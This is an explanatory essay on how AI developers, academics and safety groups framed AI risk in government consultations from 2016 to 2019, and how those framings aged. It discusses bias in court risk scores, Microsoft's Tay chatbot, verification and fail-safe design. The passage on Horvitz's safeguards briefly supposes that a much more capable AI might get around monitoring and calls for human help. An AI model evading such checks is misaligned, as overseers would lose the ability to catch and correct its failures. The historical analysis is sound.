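# How Companies Framed AI Risk in Government Consultations, 2016 to 2019, and How Those Framings Aged

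## What governments asked, who answered, and how to judge an old framing

In a consultation, a public body openly invites views before it makes policy. Between 2016 and 2020, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union held several on artificial intelligence (AI). They asked how the technology might help or harm people and what governments should do about it. The respondents were technology companies, universities, doctors' associations, privacy campaigners, disarmament groups, a few institutes that worried about machines escaping human control, and many private citizens. Most of their answers are still online.

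Companies often discuss risk in speeches and interviews, but they seldom have to answer the same written questions as their critics by the same deadline. Their consultation responses are therefore a fairly good record of how each group described the dangers of AI when the technology was much weaker. We can now check some of what they wrote against events up to December 2026.

### The consultations

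The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. It scrutinises the government and cannot make policy, but for the public its inquiries work much like any other consultation. The committee publishes its questions, anyone may send a written submission (Parliament's term is "written evidence"), and a few people testify in person. Tech City News' *UK government launches AI and robotics inquiry* (2016) gives the deadline for submissions as 29 April.

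The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) lists what the MPs had asked about: the effect on jobs and skills, whether Britain was exploiting the opportunities, whether research funding kept the country at the forefront, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Any danger other than unemployment had to come under that last phrase. The committee received 67 submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) for May names the Royal Society, the weapons campaigners Article 36, and four groups concerned with the long-term future, led by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among those who made submissions. For its June session, the committee had written evidence from Microsoft, the consultancy Deloitte and the robot maker ABB. The committee reported on 12 October 2016 and the government replied on 16 January 2017, according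 to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.

While the MPs were still at work, the White House began a consultation of its own. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used a request for information, an American procedure that asks questions without proposing a rule. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 27 June, set a deadline of 22 July and a strict limit of 2,000 words. Several of its eleven topics concerned research gaps, training and data sets. Others included the legal implications of AI, its social and economic effects, and "the safety and control issues for AI". Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials involved, counted 161 responses.

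The House of Lords, the UK's upper chamber, appointed its own AI committee a year later. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017), dated 19 July, set a deadline of 6 September and a limit of six sides of A4. Its eleven questions were more pointed than the MPs'. The peers asked how AI would develop over 5, 10 and 20 years, who was gaining most and least from it, and what to do about the "data-based monopolies" of some large corporations. They also asked whether the government should regulate AI at all, and when "black boxing", the use of systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, was acceptable. The committee had 207 pieces of evidence by the time of the House of Lords' *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, including submissions from Microsoft, IBM, Fujitsu and the governments of Canada and Japan. Neither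 British committee asked about loss of control by name, so we can infer less from a British submission that skips the subject than from an American one that does.

The US government asked for comments again in the autumn of 2018, this time on a narrower question. Its 2016 AI research plan had seven aims, including long-term research, safety and security, and the study of ethical and legal effects. In its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, asked whether to revise that plan. Each respondent could submit one response of up to ten pages between 26 September and 26 October. The list that NITRD later posted has 46 entries, including Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but not Google or Facebook. Because the request was about federal research, a company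 could answer it fully without mentioning regulation.

The other three consultations were European. The European Parliament's online questionnaire on robotics and AI, open until 1 June 2017, received 259 complete responses from individuals and 39 from organisations (Evas, 2017, *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence*). The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), written by an expert group, received more than 500 comments between 18 December 2018 and 1 February 2019. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for a law, received more than 1,200 responses between 19 February and 14 June 2020.

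### What respondents meant by AI

For most of these people AI meant machine learning, in which an algorithm searches a large set of training data for a statistical rule that connects inputs with the right outputs, instead of programmers writing the rules themselves. To build a spam filter, for example, people supply thousands of emails marked as junk or not, and the software finds the patterns that separate them. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee credited the recent progress to faster processors, more data and techniques such as deep learning, a kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple connected units.

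The famous case in 2016 was AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind. In March it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. The chair of the Commons committee, Nicola Blackwood, mentioned Go when she launched the inquiry. The match suggested that progress was fast, since many people had regarded Go as an unsolved grand challenge. But DeepMind told the MPs that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go". It was narrow AI, good at a single task. Chatbots that can discuss almost any subject were still years away. General AI, with the range of a human mind, did not exist, and experts disagreed about when it would arrive or whether it could.

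American respondents also had in mind a recent dispute about criminal justice. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a study of a commercial risk score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters took the scores of people arrested in a Florida county and checked who faced new charges over the following two years. Among those who faced none, the software had rated black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, disputed the charge of bias. It replied that roughly the same share of high-risk defendants went on to reoffend, whether they were black or white.

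Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 reoffend in group A and 20 in group B. The software flags 50 people in group A, of whom 35 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 14 reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups (70% of flagged people reoffend), and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in both (30%). But it wrongly flags 15 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (30%), compared with 6 of the 80 in group B (7.5%).

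The general rule is short. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends, the software misses a share m of those people, and a share v of its flags are correct. Then the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Even if v and m are equal across the groups, the result still rises with p. So if the groups reoffend at different rates and the software sometimes flags the wrong person, some measure of error must be unequal, and somebody has to choose which. (Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police watch and arrest, a problem that no arithmetic on the scores can resolve.) It is worth checking which of these inequalities a promise to remove "bias" refers to, though the submission often doesn't make this clear.

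In the first response in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind linked to the study as "negative publicity" for risk assessment and predicted that "newer algorithms and bigger datasets will make pre-crime units possible". Nicholson also wanted governments to require transparency for every algorithm that filters or interprets data for courts and police.

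### Four questions that define a framing

ProPublica and Nicholson described different problems with the same kind of software. ProPublica objected to unequal treatment of defendants, while Nicholson saw a useful technology that would improve with better algorithms and more data, given some openness. This is a difference in framing, which is the choice of which harm counts as the problem, what causes it, who is responsible and what remedy fits. Readers can identify a submission's framing by writing down its answers to those four questions and noting any it leaves unanswered.

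This method works even on very short texts, such as a response of fewer than a hundred words in the OSTP collection from someone who gave no affiliation. The harm the respondent describes is damage to democracy and, later, a world in which human life loses its significance to those who control AI. The cause is private ownership of a technology that advances too fast for government to regulate. Responsibility falls on "the few that control the AI", and perhaps also on lawmakers, since "our laws have no protection" against them. The remedy is to "legislate AI tech into public domain" and adopt rules that put human life above everything else.

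The remedy depends heavily on the cause. Spreading AI more widely helps if the danger is that a few people own it, but makes matters worse if the danger is that anyone might misuse it. Another respondent to the same request, from an organization called Machine Halo, saw the danger as hostile software and proposed "billions of friendly AI agents" to hunt down the "nefarious" ones, with no role for the law.

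*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis on the European Commission's 2020 consultation, also treats submissions as competing definitions of the problem. Lake found that the camps cut across industry, campaigners and public authorities. This is only one thesis on one consultation, but it gives reason not to assume that all companies framed AI alike or that every campaigner disagreed with them.

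### What can age: forecasts, priorities and recommendations

A framing as a whole is hard to call true or false, but the claims inside it are easier to judge if we separate three kinds: forecasts of what will happen, priority claims about which dangers deserve attention first, and policy recommendations about what somebody should do. The summary of *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, contains all three within a few pages.

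The most useful forecasts have a date and an outcome that anyone can observe. The peers expected that AI would enhance many jobs, that many would disappear and that many new ones would appear. It is hard to imagine a labour market that would prove this wrong, so the peers deserve little credit for being right. A respondent to OSTP who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" made a forecast that was easier to prove wrong, writing that the job "will be automated if we research AI". The research went ahead, so the number of drivers at work is evidence of whether the forecast was right. But the driver gave no date, so if the forecast has not come true, it may only be late.

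Claims about which risks should come first are harder to judge. The peers had discussed superintelligent machines but judged the real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Much of the argument between 2016 and 2019 similarly weighed near-term risk against long-term risk. Near-term risk is harm from systems in use or about to be used, such as biased decisions or unsafe vehicles. Long-term risk is harm from future systems at least as capable as people, including loss of human control. A ranking like the peers' is supported if the harms at the top turned out widespread or severe, and the ones at the bottom stayed remote or at least gave enough warning. It counts against the ranking if a danger from the bottom drew near before anyone had prepared for it. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, because people who worry about unlikely disasters expect most years to pass without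 one. Many authors also wrote that some risks should be dealt with first without meaning that the rest should be ignored.

Recommendations need yet another test. The peers wrote that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. Judging such advice means looking at how things went under a government that followed it, preferably compared with one that did the opposite. If no government followed it, people can only argue about what would have happened. Because the peers wrote "at this stage", an AI law passed years later does not refute them. Advice can also be sensible on the evidence of its day and still turn out badly, so it is fair to ask what the author could have known.

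A forecast also doesn't settle which policy to recommend. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, predicted that AI would spread rapidly and concluded that the government "must act quickly" to prepare. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, answered the same request in a paper of the same title, which urged patience and "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without first seeking approval. One could accept the prediction of rapid spread and still agree with Mercatus. A precaution against an unlikely event may also have been justified even if the event never happened.

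### Limits of the record

Respondents were self-selected rather than sampled, and those with time, staff and strong opinions were more likely to respond. Evas reported that 72% of the individuals who answered the European Parliament's 2017 consultation were men and 65% had a master's degree or more. Businesses can also outnumber the public. CEPS (2025) found that in a later EU consultation on the AI Act, over 47.2% of respondents represented industry and only 5.74% were ordinary citizens.

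Submissions are also tricky to count. The first 17 numbered responses in the OSTP file come from 14 people, because one person answered three topics separately and a student sent the same text twice. None of the 17 is from a large developer, meaning a company that builds AI systems rather than only using them. Several are a line or two long, and one is a joke about welcoming our artificial overlords. IBM appears twice on the 2018 list despite the rule of one response each, and NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a summary from the files of a US commission on AI and national security, counts only 42 respondents where the official list has 46. A total such as 161 is therefore a count of documents, and the share of submissions that mention a risk does not measure how many experts believed in it.

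The questions and length limits shaped the answers. New (2017), in *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules*, complained that the Parliament's questions seemed designed to win support for a policy based on fear. With 2,000 words to cover up to eleven topics, a company had to leave things out, so a missing risk may mean that the company thought it trivial, had nothing to add, or ran out of room. An omission is more informative when the same company repeats it across several consultations, particularly where officials had asked about the subject directly.

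A public filing is only part of what a company tells a government. OSTP warned respondents that it might post their answers online and asked them to leave out business secrets, so companies wrote for an audience that included competitors and journalists. Companies could also reach governments in other ways. NSTC, the White House council that coordinates science policy, recorded five public workshops in 2016 alongside the written responses. MPs and peers both visited DeepMind, and trade associations such as the Information Technology Industry Council filed their own answers. Private meetings are even less well documented. The submissions show what a company was willing to say publicly, but on their own they cannot establish what its executives privately believed or why they wrote as they did.

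## The AI developers: a practical tool with near-term problems that engineering can solve

Google, Microsoft and IBM all answered OSTP's request in the summer of 2016. Each described AI as a useful tool whose faults people could find and reduce, mostly through better engineering, and each wanted the government to support the technology. But they differed on which faults were serious and on how much checking a system needs before anyone relies on it.

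### Google: practical problems first

Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist, and Sarah Holland, a public policy manager, signed Google's response, which is number 145 in the OSTP collection. They called AI "not a speculative science-fiction technology but a practical software engineering tool". Their examples included Google Translate, which was handling more than 100 billion words a day in 103 languages; the company's photo service, which could find pictures of "hugs" or "border collies"; and machine learning that filtered out spam and malware.

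Corrado and Holland wrote that many discussions of machine learning were "speculative and focused on potential long-term implications and theoretical edge cases", and that researchers had a lot to work out "before society comes to confront these hypothetical questions". Google put the practical work first without calling the long-term dangers unreal. Its argument assumed, without saying so, that the hypothetical questions would not arise until the practical ones had been answered. The response gave a timeframe only for the spread of machine learning, which Google expected to continue over the next five to ten years if work on three "near-term challenges" went well. The ten years ended in July 2026, and machine learning did spread.

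The challenges were to keep research open, to concentrate on tangible problems, and to bring a wider range of people into the field. Only the tangible problems are harms to the public. Keeping research open meant continuing to publish results and share software, practices that had served the field well. Google had recently released TensorFlow, its in-house machine-learning toolkit, for anyone to use. It also hoped that people with different backgrounds would notice problems that others in the field missed.

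Google's answer to the question of harm dealt mainly with unsafe systems and discrimination. It discussed safety in general terms and referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that its researchers had just written with others. It was more specific about discrimination, citing ProPublica's investigation of the court risk score as evidence that "partial or biased data can produce discriminatory results". It therefore proposed better tools for finding such failures and the release of "complete, high quality, and robust datasets", particularly where public bodies use the software.

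The invented example in the previous section gives a rough idea of how far better data would have gone. The software wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless people in group A and 7.5% of those in group B. Suppose better data and tools raise the share of correct flags from 70% to 90% in both groups and leave the share of missed reoffenders at 30%. The formula then gives 1 × (1/9) × 0.7, or 7.8%, for group A, and 0.25 × (1/9) × 0.7, or 1.9%, for group B. The gap shrinks from 22.5 percentage points to about 6, which is a real gain for everyone who escapes a false flag. But a harmless person in group A is still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because that ratio depends only on how often each group reoffends.

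Engineers could remove this difference too, but the software would get worse in another respect. One way, in the original example, is to flag fewer people in group A until its rate of false flags also falls to 7.5%. If 70% of the flags are still to be correct, the software must then miss 82.5% of the people in group A who go on to reoffend. A legislature or a court has to decide whether that is acceptable, even if the dataset is complete. Engineering could therefore do a lot to reduce bias, but less than Google's diagnosis implied.

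Google cast the government as a "catalyst" that should pay for basic research, set up task forces on problems such as energy and public health, support computer science teaching, and use its diplomats to promote common research norms and favourable laws abroad, including on copyright. Because AI was a young field, Google asked for a "cautious and nuanced regulatory approach". It wanted agencies to write new rules only where they were needed for safety, and only for specific uses within their areas of expertise. It wanted existing agencies to handle privacy, and expected best practices and self-regulatory bodies to play an important part.

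Google assigned responsibility first to the people who build a system and then to a specialist regulator, at least in fields that have one. It did not mention job losses, although OSTP had asked about social and economic effects.

### Microsoft: more dangers, and more testing

In Microsoft's response to OSTP, David Heiner, a deputy general counsel, listed more dangers than Google did and worded them carefully. Microsoft "understand[s]" that many people are concerned about losing their jobs, and is "aware of concerns" that indiscriminate development "might place great power in the hands of a few", widening the gap between individuals and large organisations. The only one of the listed concerns that Microsoft says it "understand[s] and share[s]" is that AI could entrench old biases or create new ones.

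Even so, Microsoft, one of the world's largest technology companies, did raise the issue of concentrated power, and Google's response contains nothing similar. But Microsoft offered little to address the problem. Its closest thing to a remedy was "democratization", by which it meant tools and platforms that let many people use the best AI. That spreads the use of the technology, but people who build on a company's platform still depend on the company.

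Microsoft wanted industry, government, campaigners and researchers to agree on shared principles, and it proposed six to start the discussion. AI should assist humanity, be transparent, be efficient without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, be accountable so that humans can undo unintended harm, and guard against bias. These principles can conflict, though each is hard to object to on its own. For example, letting outsiders inspect the records a hospital system learned from makes it more transparent but less private. Microsoft did not rank the principles or name anyone to judge whether a system met them.

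The passages on failure are more concrete. They draw on a talk by Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, at a workshop on safety and control. Horvitz wanted fail-safe systems, which cause no harm, or as little as possible, when something goes wrong. This is hard because designers can't list everything that might go wrong. Microsoft called a complete list "neither mathematically possible nor computationally practical". Designers know about some of the gaps but not others, which are called "unknown unknowns".

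Horvitz had several partial answers. A system can compare the risks of its options and choose a safer one, "even if this means giving up on some potential value on the upside". For example, a car that can't tell whether the shape ahead is a plastic bag or a child should brake, even though this will sometimes mean losing a few seconds because of a bag. The system can also monitor its own performance and call for human help if something looks odd. Designers can also run several models on the same problem, so that one may catch what another misses. Microsoft added that all this needed "significantly more research", and it left open whether safety should include social and economic harm.

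Microsoft then suggested that developers introduce new capabilities in safety-critical fields through phases of study, testing and reporting, "akin to FDA clinical trials". In trials for the FDA, the US medicines regulator, a new drug goes first to a few people to check that it is safe, then to larger groups to see whether it works, and the maker can't sell it until the regulator accepts the results. Microsoft also wanted developers to disclose failure rates, people to have some redress against automated decisions, and outsiders to be able to study the data and algorithms that governments use in making policy. These ideas go well beyond anything in Google's response, but Microsoft listed them as topics for further research on best practice and didn't say who would act as regulator for the phased testing.

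On bias, Microsoft cited a study in which women were less likely than men to be shown advertisements for highly paid jobs, and concluded that researchers should learn to detect such problems during development. James Cooper, a law professor at George Mason University who also wrote to OSTP, thought the likely explanation was that advertisers bid against each other for each viewer. If other firms pay more to reach women, the job advertisement loses those auctions, and men see it more often. Cooper didn't demonstrate that this had happened. If he is right, though, the software may have worked as its designers intended, and a better-engineered model would not show the advertisement to more women.

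In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter. Users soon had it repeating abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. On 28 June, a few weeks before the OSTP deadline, the Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Dave Coplin, Microsoft's chief envisioning officer, about Tay. Coplin said that the company had been naive and regretted what happened. He said users had coached Tay in bad language, much as a teenager might teach a younger brother to be rude at dinner, and that Microsoft would build in filters next time. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot, had held 40 million conversations with Chinese teenagers without any such trouble.

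Jim Dowd, one of the MPs, asked whether nobody at a company full of clever people had seen this coming. Coplin replied that Tay was a research project, and so "would not go through the same rigour as a product". This exception is large, because Twitter's users used Tay just as they would a product, and staged testing won't catch many problems if a company can skip it by calling a release research. Microsoft's proposal to OSTP was meant for safety-critical fields such as transport and medicine, so it probably would not have covered Tay anyway.

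Coplin and Google also explained bias differently. Coplin told the committee that every algorithm contains "all the biases that exist in the humans who created it", which would suggest hiring a more diverse group of programmers. Google mostly blamed the data, which calls for better datasets. For machine learning, Google's explanation is usually the better one, since a model trained on arrest records can learn a bias that none of its programmers holds. But Coplin was partly right, because people also choose the data and decide what the model should predict.

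Coplin wanted society to "hold the people who write the algorithms accountable", which is blunter than anything Heiner sent to Washington. Coplin thought industry, government, campaigners and users should decide together how to do this. Coplin also agreed with Dowd that these systems processed language without understanding it, and considered even the term "artificial intelligence" "bogus at this point".

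### IBM: trust as the obstacle

IBM sent OSTP only a covering note, in which Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president of IBM Research, linked to a 2,000-word essay. Several news sites reprinted long passages of the essay. Futurism's *IBM Made a ‘Crash Course’ For The White House* lists the essay's headings, which show that IBM rearranged OSTP's topics, putting the use of AI for public good first, safety and control eighth, and legal questions ninth.

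In its conclusion, reproduced by the North Carolina technology news site WRAL TechWire, IBM wrote that AI's benefits "far outweigh its risks", and that the risks people had identified were "often overstated" and "can in any case be managed and mitigated". No sentence in Google's or Microsoft's response is as confident. IBM seems to have been confident because it built "task-specific or domain-specific" tools. It expected them to develop gradually, from tool to assistant, then to collaborator, coach and mediator, because they were still very hard to build.

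Throughout its conclusion, IBM treats delay as the harm to avoid, since the right policies could bring AI's benefits sooner. It asked policymakers for four things, none of them a safeguard against faulty systems: a fact-based dialogue about what AI can and can't do, social and economic policies to deploy it for the public good, education and workforce programmes, and long-range research.

IBM thought a lack of trust might hold the technology back. In the essay, as extracts in PYMNTS's *IBM Schools White House On AI* show, it predicted that people would come to trust AI through experience, as they trust a cash machine to register a deposit: "we trust things that behave as we expect them to." The comparison works for some uses of AI and badly for others. A bank customer soon finds out if a deposit has gone missing. But when someone is refused a loan because of a computer's score, neither they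 nor the lender can usually find out whether the score was wrong, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. Where mistakes stay hidden, people may use a system for years and come to trust it without good reason.

As well as relying on experience, IBM called for best practices to guide "the safe and ethical management of AI", in a passage of the essay that FedScoop's *Experts* quotes. These would cover social norms and values, accountability for algorithms, compliance with existing law, and privacy. IBM added that it was developing such a system with its partners. The company and its partners would therefore write the new rules, leaving the state to enforce existing law. Banavar (2016) was slightly more cautious in *Charting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay for IBM's own site, writing that people should take "great care" when they deploy tools as powerful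 as these.

IBM also urged policymakers to make "cognitive computing" the main thrust of AI policy. This was IBM's own term for systems such as Watson, its best-known AI product, so officials who took the advice would have written one supplier's vocabulary into public policy. IBM may have sincerely believed in the approach it sold, and we can't tell from the essay whether commercial interest shaped the advice.

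Outside the consultation, IBM was harsher about its critics. In a 2017 letter to Congress, quoted in Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*, IBM's David Kenny rejected the "dystopian views" of "fearful prophets" who expected mass unemployment or an AI overlord. Kenny wrote that anyone who actually did the science would see that the technology "does not support the fear-mongering". Guruduth Banavar, who sent in IBM's essay, took the long-term possibilities more seriously than the essay's conclusion suggests. In *Guruduth Banavar Interview*, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked about the principle that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves matching care. "I strongly believe this," Banavar replied, and warned against assuming any upper limit on machine intelligence. Banavar still expected people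 and machines working together to do better than autonomous AI.

IBM filed another response in 2018, *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, and in 2019 it answered a request about AI standards from NIST, the US standards agency. In the 2019 response, IBM described AI as "an emerging general-purpose technology". Economists use "general-purpose technology" to mean something that many industries use, like electricity, rather than a machine with general intelligence, so the phrase doesn't conflict with the 2016 description of AI as task-specific tools.

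IBM gave its most detailed account of a technical risk on 7 November 2017, when its engineer James Luke appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in London. Witnesses from SAP and Sage, two business-software companies, appeared with him. The transcript is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. IBM had said that AI systems should be able to explain themselves. Lord Hollick pointed out that other witnesses thought this impossible, and asked whether anyone could work out why a driverless car had crashed if it ploughed into a bus queue.

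Luke answered by separating the algorithm from the system around it. Nobody could yet say why a neural network (the layered kind of model behind deep learning) had put an image in one category rather than another. But in a driverless car, many components feed a decision engine, including a camera system, a laser that measures distances, satellite positioning and a siren detector, and designers can make the engine record the reasons for its decisions. Luke gave an example in a written note: the car pulled over because one component detected a siren behind it, another identified an emergency vehicle, and the road was straight enough to stop safely. If nobody can explain how the camera system recognised the vehicle, the system can at least retrieve the most similar images from its training data.

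This would help an accident investigator a good deal, since it shows which component gave the wrong information, but it doesn't show why. Similar training pictures are a clue, but the network may have reacted to something else they share, such as the weather. The approach also needs a system built from separate parts that pass information to each other. Luke was sure that complex systems would have to be built that way, and mocked the idea that one could "throw" enough data at a learning algorithm and it would "suddenly learn how to do things such as drive vehicles". Outside driving, at least, his view has aged poorly. Large language models got most of their abilities from training one big network on enormous amounts of data, and such a network has far fewer separate parts whose outputs could help explain what it did.

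The peers also asked about ethics. Luke said that IBM would not have lasted a century without it, but he asked whether AI was really different from any other new computer system, saying, "I do not know if there is a particular reason to single out AI." The committee's chairman asked whether the companies held their customers to ethical principles by contract. SAP's Andrew de Rozairo said they did not: "We cannot mandate what they do with these systems." Kriti Sharma of Sage worried that ethical work in the industry still depended on individual volunteers. If developers can't answer for what customers do, and regulators shouldn't single out AI, then much of the responsibility falls on the customer, who may understand the system least.

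### Developers that were harder to hear

The peers held public sessions with IBM and the chip maker NVIDIA, but not with Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon or OpenAI. A company could still send written evidence, as Microsoft did, but nobody could press it with a follow-up question like the one Hollick put to Luke. In the United States, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI answered the 2018 request about research, while Google and Facebook did not. Of all these companies, Facebook appears least in the record. It came up at the Lords hearing only when de Rozairo listed it, with Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as a founder of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with human-rights and civil-liberties groups.

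DeepMind's remark to the MPs about AlphaGo's limits fits the framing of AI as a narrow tool. The peers visited the company on 13 September 2017, but what they heard about it in public came from others.

The most informative was Julian Huppert, a former MP who chaired a panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind's health business. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind patient records for an app called Streams, and got five years' free use of the app in return. Huppert told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that there had been "serious problems with that deal". DeepMind had assumed that the transfer was lawful if the hospital approved it. The UK's data protection regulator had since criticised how patients were informed. The trouble came from a contract and a mistaken view of the law, not from AI, which Streams did not use.

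DeepMind itself came up with the review panel as a remedy, and the arrangement was unusual. The nine members had signed no confidentiality agreement, and they had a budget, which they used to hire a lawyer to examine the Royal Free contract and a firm to test DeepMind's security. They published their findings, including the security test, which found only minor faults. Huppert described the panel as "essentially holding a gun to their heads". That may overstate its power, since DeepMind paid the bills and could presumably have ended the arrangement, but none of the American submissions offered outsiders comparable access.

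### The case for this view in 2016

It is easy to read these documents now as complacent. In 2016 the developers had a good case, and parts of it still hold.

The known harms came from narrow systems. A risk score used in courts treated defendants unequally, an advertising system showed some jobs mostly to men, and a chatbot repeated abusive language. Each case had victims, or at least a record to study, and researchers could design experiments around it. Nobody could run comparable experiments on a machine with human-level abilities, because none existed. An official with a limited budget could reasonably fund research on narrow systems first, because it would produce findings.

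Work on current failures may also help with future ones. Horvitz's methods for unknown unknowns include choosing the cautious option, watching for odd behaviour and calling a human. These are sensible for a car and would be for a much more capable system, although such a system might get around them. If Google was right about the order of work, its near-term programme also helped prepare for more capable systems.

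The developers could also argue that "AI" was too loose a category to regulate. Luke told the peers that people see a problem as an AI problem until someone solves it, and then call it ordinary computing. Legislators would have had to decide whether a law on AI covered spam filters. The dangers also depend on the use. When Viscount Ridley raised a report that IBM had trained its Watson health system on data from a single New York cancer centre, Sobia Raza of the PHG Foundation, a health policy group, replied that medicine already had ways to test whether a device works on the patients who will use it. A general AI regulator would have had to learn what a medicines regulator already knows about such testing, as well as the equivalent for cars, loans and courts.

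Delaying AI systems could also harm people. Google was about to publish research on using machine learning to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a fast-growing cause of blindness that doctors can often treat if they catch it early. If a rule had delayed such a system for two years, some people might have lost their sight. They would not have known that regulation was the reason, so they would not have complained.

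The fear of an overreaction also had some basis. Kyle Bogosian, a student at Tulane University, wrote to OSTP that many people at the safety workshop, including Ed Felten of the White House, were afraid that AI research would lose support because of lurid stories about superintelligence. But he drew a different conclusion than Google did, arguing that researchers on long-term safety didn't want to cut AI funding either and that the two camps should avoid drawing "battle lines".

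Even at the time, the developers' case was weakest on why long-term questions should wait. The developers gave good reasons to start with biased data and unsafe cars, but no reason to postpone the long-term questions, even though a government could have funded a small amount of work on them alongside the rest. Google and IBM did not estimate how long the wait might be. Microsoft had less need to, because it never dismissed the long-term debate and listed "safety and controllability" among the issues worth raising before AI was in wide use.

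The table compares the three companies' answers.

| Developer | Risks named | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (OSTP, 2016) | Unsafe systems; discrimination | Partial or biased data; too narrow a range of people in the field | Engineering research; fuller datasets; rules from expert agencies for specific uses; self-regulation |
| Microsoft (OSTP and Commons, 2016) | Bias; lost jobs; concentrated power; unforeseen failures; abuse of chatbots | Biased data and programmers; situations that designers can't foresee; hostile users | Shared principles; fail-safe design; staged testing; disclosure of failure rates; joint work on policy |
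| IBM (OSTP, 2016; Lords, 2017) | Delayed benefits; lack of trust; decisions that nobody can explain | Exaggerated fears; little experience of AI; opaque algorithms | Public dialogue; education and research; best practices alongside existing law; systems that record their reasons |

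## Researchers and long-term safety groups: agreed on research, divided on loss of control

Most academics who answered the consultations agreed with Google that machines with human-level abilities were a long way off. They were less confident than the companies that anyone knew how to check the AI already on sale. A few institutes studying the long-term future shared this doubt, and added that people might one day lose control of far more capable systems. Both groups wanted governments to fund much the same research, though they disagreed about what might happen without it.

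### Checking systems that learn

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, wrote to the Commons committee jointly with the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), a panel of leading computing researchers. The two groups wrote that formal modelling and verification of AI was "still very much in its infancy".

Verifying software means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that it will always do certain things and never do others. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016 that engineers could now largely do this for software that stays the same, if they were willing to invest in it. Verifying software that adapts, he said, was "an area of science that we do not really know how to do".

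In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, the roboticist Alan Winfield gave MPs two reasons why systems that learn are hard to verify. The first was that engineers verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour won't change, so the result is no longer valid once the system has learned something. The second was the black box problem, meaning that nobody could say why a neural network had made a particular decision. IBM's James Luke later admitted this problem to the peers.

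Developers can get around the first difficulty by stopping the learning before release and testing the frozen version. Even then, a proof requires an exact statement of what the system should do, and nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. Winfield thought the black box problem might be insoluble for neural networks, but that designers could avoid it by using other kinds of AI. However, nearly all of the most capable systems built since then are neural networks.

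AAAI and UKCRC called verification a "prerequisite for informed certification and regulation". That requirement complicates Microsoft's idea of staged trials like those for new drugs, because a regulator can't certify a property that nobody knows how to measure.

In *Written evidence (AIC0208)* (2017), Ansgar Koene, who studied algorithmic bias at the University of Nottingham, told the Lords committee that people can in principle trace an AI decision "step by step", which appears to contradict Winfield. Both were right in a sense. An engineer can list every calculation a network performs, but the list may run to millions of lines and still not show which facts about a loan applicant mattered.

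Koene therefore asked for "meaningful transparency", which people affected by a decision could understand and use to challenge it. Companies would not have to publish their code. Instead, a neutral body, perhaps with links to the government, could examine it in confidence and certify the system. Koene pointed to Andrew Tutt's paper "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the medicines regulator that Microsoft had also taken as a model.

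### Bias, skills and public trust

Koene also divided bias into two kinds. One is needed for the task, as when a hospital's software picks out frail patients so that doctors see them sooner. The other isn't needed, is often unintended, and stays hidden until someone looks for it. Koene's example was common face-detection software that didn't detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a black researcher at MIT, until she put on a white mask.

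This distinction helps with face detection but much less with the court risk score, where unequal rates of false flags are arguably inherent in the task. Koene warned that a completely unbiased algorithm was "an unrealistic ideal", which fits the arithmetic better than Google's confidence in fuller datasets.

AAAI and UKCRC reported a worldwide shortage of experts with doctorates. Google, Facebook, Amazon and others were opening laboratories in Britain and offering much higher salaries than universities. The two bodies presented this as a staffing problem, but the hiring also meant that many of the people best able to examine commercial AI were going to work for the companies that sold it.

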